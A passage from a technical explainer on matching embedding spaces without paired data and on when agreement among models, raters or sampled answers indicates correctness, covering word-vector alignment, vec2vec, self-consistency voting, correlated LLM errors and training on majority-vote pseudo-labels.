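The label-free results are close to those with a human dictionary, so the starting point explains most of the failure. The original Japanese results also suggest this, because VecMap worked from Japanese to English but not from English to Japanese. Both directions compare the same two clouds of word vectors, so a symmetry in the clouds would have affected both.

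Compression also removes differences that help to identify words. When Søgaard and colleagues reduced all their embeddings to 40 dimensions, accuracy rose from almost nothing to 13.53% for Estonian, 15.33% for Finnish and 24.17% for Greek, but fell to 50.33% for Spanish. Li and colleagues avoid this loss by returning to the full embeddings once they have a good starting dictionary.

### When there is too little text

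In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) attribute much of the mismatch between languages' word vectors to small corpora and short training. They fitted their mappings to dictionaries of 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs, so their scores reflect how well the two sets of vectors can be made to fit, and a bad start to a label-free search can't explain them.

One experiment matched English with itself, using one set of embeddings from the full English Wikipedia and another from a sample of it. A perfect score required a sample of 1 million sentences for frequent words and 5 million for infrequent ones, so too little data can cause errors even when there is no difference between the languages. Most low-resource languages have fewer sentences than that in their Wikipedias.

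Vulić and colleagues also tested how much of Spanish's advantage over Basque comes from having more text. They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 if its correct translation comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. With the full Wikipedias, mapping from English scored 0.757 for Spanish and 0.466 for Basque. When they matched the Spanish sample to the Basque one in size and topics, and reduced the words in both to their basic forms, the gap shrank from 0.291 to 0.129.

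The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank because the Spanish score fell to 0.533. The Basque score fell too, to 0.404. So the experiment shows that Spanish would be much harder to match if it had only as much text as Basque, but not that Basque would become easy if it had as much text as Spanish. The Quechua result has the same limitation. With samples of about 409,000 words, Spanish scored 0.081 and Quechua 0.060.

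More text isn't always enough, either. Søgaard and colleagues repeated the Finnish test with a corpus of 1.7 billion words and still got 0.0%. But that test used the label-free search, which may have started badly however good the embeddings were.

### Telling a failed search from a tie

Suppose someone obtains the correct dictionary afterwards and scores it by the method's own criterion, such as how well it preserves distances. If the correct match scores better than the method's match, the search failed, and a better search could help. If they score the same, the data don't identify the match, and searching longer won't help. If the correct match scores worse, the two clouds differ so much that the criterion favours a wrong answer.

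A seed dictionary can help in all three cases, so we can't tell from its success which one applies. Changing only the search gives stronger evidence. When Søgaard and colleagues changed only the random starting point, about one run in ten on Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as runs on Turkish. For Thai, iterative dimension reduction succeeded even without removing any direction from the final embeddings. The failures on these four languages therefore look like failed searches. The remaining gap between Spanish and Basque looks like a real mismatch, since the mapping had a dictionary to work from. The failures across text sources and between skip-gram and CBOW could be either.

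Unlike the language experiments, *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) demonstrates an exact tie, using colours. To test whether two people, or a person and a neural network, perceive colours in the same way, researchers sometimes record how similar each pair of colours appears to each participant, then match the two sets of colours using only those similarities. If the colours are nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel, and perceived similarity depends only on distance around the wheel, rotating the correct matching by one to eight steps gives a wrong matching that fits equally well.

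When Xu and Kanan increased the number of restarts from 5 to 320, the average error on the simulated colour wheel fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. Adding more evenly spaced hues did not help either, because a wheel with 72 hues is as symmetric as one with nine. With nine irregularly chosen colours, the same method succeeded even with the fewest restarts. People's judgements of the wheel's nine hues were uneven enough to make one match better than the others, and more restarts raised the rate of perfect matches from 62% to 100%.

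They then tested 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models, matching each set with itself by comparing two halves of its units. With the same models and search method, 75.3% of the matches were badly wrong for the evenly spaced hues, compared with 2.2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

Exact symmetries are rare outside designed experiments. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) proves that two models of the same data can be matched uniquely if and only if the data have no symmetry that preserves both distances and frequencies, and that an arbitrarily small change to the frequencies can remove every such symmetry.

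Near-symmetries are more common than exact ones and can be just as harmful. For example, a photograph of a face is about as likely as its mirror image. Syrota and colleagues matched pairs of models trained on photographs of celebrities, and matching by distances alone failed in 10 of 35 runs. They rescued three of these by first comparing how each face's distances to all the other faces are distributed, which resembles the sorted lists in VecMap. So a better search can sometimes exploit a small asymmetry. In the other seven runs, their method still matched faces to their mirror images.

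### Do neural networks share a structure?

The same questions arise for neural networks. The way a network encodes its inputs as vectors is often called its representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network trains only on text and another only on images. If this is true, it should become possible to match networks' representations by their structure, much as Conneau and colleagues matched languages.

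The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model encodes the images and a language model encodes the captions. For each item i, let N_a(i) be its k nearest neighbours among the images and N_b(i) its k nearest neighbours among the captions. The agreement for that item is

sᵢ = |N_a(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

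Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test captures only coarse similarity. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, and both models will find it. In a large collection, the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. With 1,024 items, the average agreement was 0.135, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. With 15 million items, the average agreement was 0.008.

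Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew. Two vision models, or two language models, also continued to agree closely in large collections. So images and text seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. This suggests that, without labels, matching the concept "cat" to pictures of cats should be much easier than finding the one caption that belongs to a particular picture.

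Some similarity also comes from the measure or the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random, untrained values. It attributes a substantial part of the convergence to shared architecture. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusts the usual measures to account for network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, this correction removes most of the evidence for global convergence but leaves the agreement between neighbours. They think the remaining agreement is again coarse, because the collections were small.

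Researchers also disagree about whether agreement between vision and language models keeps rising as language models get stronger. Koepke and colleagues find that the gain levels off with recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Both studies find that agreement between vision and language remains well below agreement between models of the same kind. In support of the hypothesis, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

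### Translating between text-embedding models

Matching works best between models that encode the same kind of data. A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector, and different models give the same passage very different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates vectors from one model to another without any passage encoded by both. One motive was security. Someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the space of a known model and recover information about the original text.

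For each model, vec2vec uses one small network to convert vectors into a shared space and another to convert them back out. Like CycleGAN, it combines adversarial distribution matching with a round-trip condition. It also requires any two passages to be as similar after translation as before. This requirement resembles the restriction to rotations in word matching, though vec2vec allows more complicated maps.

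Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. For pairs of models built on different base networks, it was correct 82% to 100% of the time. Pairs that share a base network are a weaker test, because their vectors were often close enough to match without translation.

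Accuracy depended on the amount and kind of data. When vec2vec had a million vectors from one model, it got 1% right with 10,000 vectors from the other, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. Translation from the GTR model to the E5 model was 84% accurate on text like the training text but 1% accurate on medical records. Accuracy was also close to zero from the GTE model to CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, although it was 72% from CLIP to the Granite model.

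Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best result from several starting points. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed either the round-trip condition or the similarity condition, which they take as evidence that each is necessary. But accuracy also fell to zero when they kept all the conditions and didn't tune the training settings, so a zero could mean that training had failed to find a solution. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the adversarial training with a simpler procedure that looks for a linear map, on the hypothesis that a linear map is enough.

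Many embedding models are trained with a loss that pushes their vectors to spread evenly over a sphere. Syrota and colleagues point out that a perfectly even distribution looks the same after any rotation, so no method could identify the correct match from separate samples of passages. Since vec2vec succeeds on separate samples, real embeddings must be uneven enough to break this symmetry.

If both models encode the same items in an unknown order, matching is possible even when the encodings are drawn evenly from a sphere. A random sample is irregular, so each item has its own pattern of distances to the others. Matching shuffled copies of one collection is therefore an easier test than matching two separate collections, and results from the two tests aren't comparable.

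Models can also seem to differ because distances between their vectors don't reliably reflect distances in the data. Syrota and colleagues trained image models on pictures of clothing, with different assumptions about how the vectors should be distributed. The best existing label-free method matched 6.5% of test images correctly. Even a rotation fitted to the true pairs matched only 7.1%, so a better search for rotations would not have helped. They instead measured how much the decoded picture changes along a path from one vector to another. With these distances, and a map that can bend as well as rotate, they matched 87.1% without labels. This approach requires networks that turn vectors back into data, which someone with only a stolen database of vectors would not have.

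### Matching images to words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match categories of images to their names. They averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of each category, and a language model's vectors for descriptions of it. Let X_ij be the similarity between categories i and j in the vision model, and Y_ij the corresponding similarity in the language model. The task is to find the reordering π that minimises

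Σ l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j)),

where l measures the difference between two similarities and the sum runs over all pairs of categories. This is a quadratic assignment problem. The number of reorderings grows so fast that a leading commercial solver failed with fewer than 30 categories.

Schnaus and colleagues developed a solver that also computes a lower bound on the best possible score. If a match reaches the bound, no other match can score better, so any errors in it must come from the data or the criterion, not the search. This check doesn't require knowing the correct match.

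Researchers tested 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets and found matches well above chance for many sets of categories. Accuracy depended heavily on which categories they included, so they also developed a way to select sets likely to match. Koepke and colleagues object that such experiments use a limited number of categories and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text.

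More recent work matches individual images and captions. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that most combinations of vision and language models can be aligned well without pairs, and that its method beats vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on average on every dataset. Its main measure is the share of candidates that lie closer to an item than the true match does. This share can be low even when the top candidate is usually wrong. If it is 1% among 10,000 captions, 100 captions still rank ahead of the correct one. The similarity between the two models' geometries predicted success, but like the graph distance for languages, it was measured on known pairs. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes using collections of models instead of a single pair to make the matching reliable.

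A good fit between two models doesn't show that the match could have been found without labels. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models approximately match after a rotation. Adding a rotated word vector to part of an image's encoding changed which object a model reported in that part of the image. The rotation was fitted to a set of known words, though, so the result shows that the structures are similar but not whether structure alone would identify the match.

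### Translation for languages with little text

Researchers are still trying to build dictionaries for such languages without labels. *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024) combines several improvements to VecMap that earlier studies had tested separately, including Li and colleagues' dimension reduction.

Most practical translation systems instead train one model on many languages at once, using translated text where it exists and ordinary text elsewhere, and they often add back-translation. Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, covers 200 languages and was trained partly on translated sentences that a program had found on the web. In the same year, Google added 24 languages to Google Translate using a model trained without translated examples for them. That model was trained on translations between other languages, though, so it did not rely on structure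 alone. General-purpose language models can also translate, but their training text contains translations that nobody deliberately put there, so it is hard to tell how well they could translate without any.

Without any translated text, the clearest results for distant languages are still word lists, with accuracies between about 14% and 56% in Li and colleagues' tests. Søgaard and colleagues questioned whether fully label-free methods are needed, since identically spelled words take no extra work to obtain and make matching more reliable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 150 word pairs were enough. A bilingual speaker could write those down in an afternoon, but nobody can supply even one such pair for whale communication.

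## When does agreement between answers show that they are right?

Matching two languages relies on the many relations within each one. Agreement between separate answers to the same question is a simpler constraint. People use it when they ask for a second opinion, and developers use it when they ask a language model the same question forty times and keep the most common answer. How strongly agreement indicates that an answer is right depends mostly on how the sources go wrong.

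### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three sources answer a long list of yes/no questions. Under two assumptions, their agreement determines how accurate each source is. The first is that they err independently given the truth. Once we know the correct answer to a question, learning that one source got it wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. The second is that each source is equally likely to err whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

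Let +1 stand for "yes" and −1 for "no". Let source i be right with probability pᵢ, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. For each pair of sources i and j, let the correlation cᵢⱼ be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. This equals the average product of their answers, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

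The number aᵢ is the average product of source i's answer and the truth. Since the truth multiplied by itself is always 1, multiplying both answers by the truth leaves their product unchanged, and independence then gives cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. It follows that

c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = a₁².

For example, if the sources are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, the values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An observer who doesn't know these accuracies sees the first two sources agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. These rates give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. The formula gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first source is 90% accurate. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

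The square root could also be −0.8. In that case the sources are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate, and every true answer is the opposite of what it seemed. Ratings alone can never rule out this swap of "true" and "false". *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) rules it out by assuming that more than half of the sources beat guessing.

Jaffe and colleagues also drop the second assumption. They use how the sources' answers vary together, in pairs and in threes, to estimate how common true items are and how accurate each source is on true items and on false items. Their method still assumes independent errors. They prove that when questions have more than two possible answers, averages and pairwise statistics are generally not enough to recover every error rate.

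### When one source copies another

Suppose the first source is 90% accurate, the second is 80% accurate, and the third simply repeats the second. Then c₁₂ and c₁₃ are both 0.48, and c₂₃ is 1. The formula gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.2304, so a₁ = 0.48 and the first source looks 74% accurate. For the second source, a₂² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so it looks 100% accurate.

Anyone who trusted these estimates would follow the copied source on every question and be right 80% of the time. A simple majority vote would give the same answers. If the third source had been equally accurate but independent, the majority would have been right 92.8% of the time.

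The formula has a correction for dependence. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) subtracts from c₂₃ the part that comes from dependence between the second and third sources, which it writes as ε:

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃ − ε).

In the example, independent sources would have c₂₃ = 0.36, so ε is 0.64 and the formula again gives a₁ = 0.8. But we only know ε because we know the accuracies. If half of the true answers are "yes", we can't tell from the three sets of answers whether two of the sources are perfect or one is 80% accurate and the other is its copy.

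A fourth source can reveal that some sources share errors, but not which ones. Suppose it is independent and 70% accurate. The first source's accuracy is then 90% when calculated from sources 1, 2 and 4, but 74% when calculated from sources 1, 2 and 3. These estimates conflict, so some sources must share errors. All the answers fit the explanation that the third source copied the second, but they also fit one in which the second and third are both perfect and the first and fourth, at 74% and 62% accuracy, tend to make the same mistakes.

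### From juries to patient records

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about agreement. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and jurors err independently, then the majority verdict becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three, 90% in a jury of nine, and more than 99.99% in a jury of 101.

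Condorcet's theorem takes the jurors' accuracy as given. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the accuracy of people who record facts about patients when the true facts are unknown. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer. It estimates each observer's error rates as if that guess were right, then revises the guess to give more weight to the observers who now look reliable, repeating both steps until the results stop changing. It is still the standard way to combine unreliable raters. Jaffe and colleagues point out that it is only guaranteed to reach a solution that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one.

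Platanios, Blum and Mitchell developed another approach in 2014, based on agreement rates. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two yes/no classifiers, and e₁₂ the rate at which both are wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Three classifiers give three such equations. If errors are independent, the joint error rate e₁₂ equals e₁e₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so the only unknowns are the three individual error rates and we can solve for them. Otherwise each pair's joint error rate is a separate unknown, which makes six unknowns for three equations. More classifiers don't help, because every new equation adds another joint error rate. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the same point about this approach: the correlation between two classifiers' errors can vary independently of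 their error rates, so no algebra can derive one from the other.

Logical constraints add some information. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) consider classifiers for several related questions, such as whether a word names a city and whether it names an animal. If two categories are mutually exclusive, a classifier that answers "yes" to both must be wrong about at least one. They used both agreement and such violations to estimate accuracies to within a few percentage points on four real datasets.

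### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A single witness is therefore wrong more often than right. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the probability that they are right is

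0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

If three witnesses agree, the probability that their answer is right is 96%. Agreement between unreliable witnesses can be convincing because there are many possible wrong answers, so mistaken witnesses rarely give the same one.

If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 40%. If the witnesses know nothing and name people at random, it stays at 10%, however many of them agree. So agreement strengthens a case only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each does better than chance. Mistaken witnesses must also tend to name different people. If they all name the same innocent look-alike, two independent witnesses will both name the look-alike 36% of the time and both name the culprit 16% of the time, so they will be right in only 31% of the cases where they agree.

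Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) examine stories whose parts support each other without being identical. Both books prove versions of the result that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent story is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even for independent witnesses who each have some credibility. How much coherence adds to a story's probability depends on how reliable the witnesses are and how probable the story was to begin with.

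### Taking a vote among one model's answers

Self-consistency decoding applies majority voting to a single language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. This is called chain-of-thought prompting.
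2. Sample many responses to the question. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so drawing at random from these probabilities produces different reasoning each time.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

One of Wang and colleagues' questions is how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. When the model always chose the most probable next piece of text, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two of the sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more than mistaken ones do.

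Self-consistency with 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same model gained 12.5 points on a set of algebra questions but only 3.5 points on a set of science questions, where it already scored 85.2%. Varying the reasoning at random helped more than varying the prompt. LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% on GSM8K without voting, 19.2% with a vote over 40 reorderings of the worked examples in the prompt, and 27.7% with self-consistency.

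Voting also helps some, but not all, models that handle images. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on mathematical questions about pictures. Compared with a single chain of thought, voting raised the scores of three open models by 8 to 10 points and of a GPT model by 2 points, but lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by half a point.

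### More samples of the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth. Samples from one model are not, because they all reflect its misconceptions, so taking more of them won't necessarily make a reasonably good model nearly perfect. Suppose that 70% of a model's samples are correct overall. A large enough vote will answer nearly every question correctly if the model is right 70% of the time on each one, but accuracy will stay at 70% if the model is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

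Whether a vote tends to get a single question right depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than each of the wrong ones. The table shows roughly how often a vote is right when the two leading answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, the other samples are spread over many answers, and ties are broken at random.

| Samples | Correct answer 40%, top rival 35% | Correct answer 35%, top rival 40% |
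|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 40 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 79% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call the difference between the probability of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival the vote margin. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the chance of an error shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, and the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially if it is negative. The rate depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. If u is the probability of the leading answer and v that of the answer it must beat, the chance that v's answer wins a vote of b samples is at most

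(1 − (√u − √v)²)ᵇ.

For 40% and 35%, the term in brackets is about 0.998, so even with 1,000 samples the bound guarantees only that the second answer wins less than about 19% of the time. The table shows it actually wins about 3% of the time.

An observer can count votes to estimate the size of the gap between the two leading answers, but not to tell whether the correct answer is ahead. The votes would be the same whichever of the two were correct, so more samples cannot settle the question.

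Li and Long took nine samples per problem from two models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On most of these problems, the model never produced the correct answer. For both models, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems, where a perfect judge could have selected it.

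Extra samples are therefore most useful for questions with a small positive margin. Li and Long tested a rule that takes a few samples first, then takes more on questions that look close. With an average budget of nine samples per problem, it made 42 errors on 659 school mathematics problems, compared with 44 for a fixed nine, and used slightly fewer samples. With an average budget of five, it did worse than a fixed five. The rule cannot distinguish a narrow lead for the right answer from one for a wrong answer, so some of its extra samples make a wrong majority more likely. The same problem affects developers who train a model on its own majority answers.

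### How much confidence a large majority deserves

Even if the most common answer is sometimes wrong, a large majority might still be a useful sign of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using a low share as a warning. Later results on harder questions are less encouraging.

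Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computing class had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is the maximum, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. As in the witness example, the difference may be partly because two wrong answers are much more likely to match by chance when there are three wrong options than when there are 999.

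GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers. At least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of the GPQA cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. Its majority answers were also slightly more accurate overall (52% versus 48% for GPT-4.1). Ding suggests that training on human ratings may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

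Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options for 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option in every order for only 35% of them. Both models tested chose the option in position D less often than they should have, whatever its content. Voting over samples with the same option order can't correct this bias, since every sample shares it, but voting across different orders might.

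A smaller test with newer Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The test was too small for precise comparisons. Ding also found that a minority of GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so some of these high-agreement errors may come from faults in the benchmark.

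Vote share is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped as soon as a clear consensus formed, which cut the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate. Stopping early works whether the consensus is right or wrong, because more samples would rarely have changed it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Polling models from different companies may not fully correct the misconceptions that one model's samples share, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average in the Helm collection, which has 71 models, compared with 33% if models picked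 among the wrong options at random. In Hugging Face's collection, which has 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. But even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities, more accurate models shared more errors with each other, which is a reason to doubt that better models will make better panels. Part of the explanation may be that the questions strong models still get wrong have especially tempting wrong options. The models could then share errors without having learned them from a common source, though the effect on a vote would be the same.

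Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1 / 0.391, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

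All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings.

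*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found even stronger overlap on a legal benchmark.

In a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
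| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Sentence inference, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence inference, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |

The last column is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on Kohli's first set of sentences, so the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

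Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole group is wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two err independently of each other. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, and each possible combination of wrong models is equally likely, any two still err independently and all three are wrong on 25% of questions. If the number is always even, and the possible combinations are again equally likely, the three are never all wrong.

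*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general version and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Therefore, neither voting nor any rule for choosing one model's answer could exceed 94.8% accuracy with these models. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems.

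### What contradictions can prove

Some shared errors are detectable without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study cases in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

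The first term is the rate expected if errors were independent, and the second is the excess. With both error rates at 20% and ρ = 0.36, the result is 9.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. So a more accurate second model can be a better check than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures are for probes that read the models' activations, and a second type of probe showed no reduction.

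Pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", can reveal shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error without assuming that the models err independently.

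The minimum error rate that contradictions establish can be far below the true rate. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone could establish an error rate of only 2% to 11%. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent.

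When both models make this error, their answers look the same as when both are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of such errors cannot be identified from unlabelled answers, because swapping which claim is true turns one case into the other without changing any answer. The check counts contradictions, so it becomes less useful as models become more consistent, and it cannot detect any errors in a model that never contradicts itself.

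## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers?

Self-consistency decoding does not change the model. Developers can also train the model on its majority answers, treating each one as correct (a "pseudo-label"). Accuracy often rises a great deal at first. But training also changes the answers that go into the next vote, so a large majority may eventually reflect the training rather than the evidence for an answer.

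### Using the vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For mathematics problems, the scores usually come from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the same questions that will later test it, but without the answers:

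1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model, using 32 of the responses, so that rewarded responses become more probable and the others less probable.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model, which produces new votes.

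The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

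After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, its single responses were more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 64 responses on every benchmark tested. This exceeds what one might expect, which is that training would only bring single responses up to the accuracy of the original vote. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as much as it did when they trained it with the true answers.

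Zuo and colleagues also asked why training works on AIME, where most majority answers are wrong at first. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten responses give 5 twice, 7 once and seven other answers once each. The pseudo-label is 5, which is wrong, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were.

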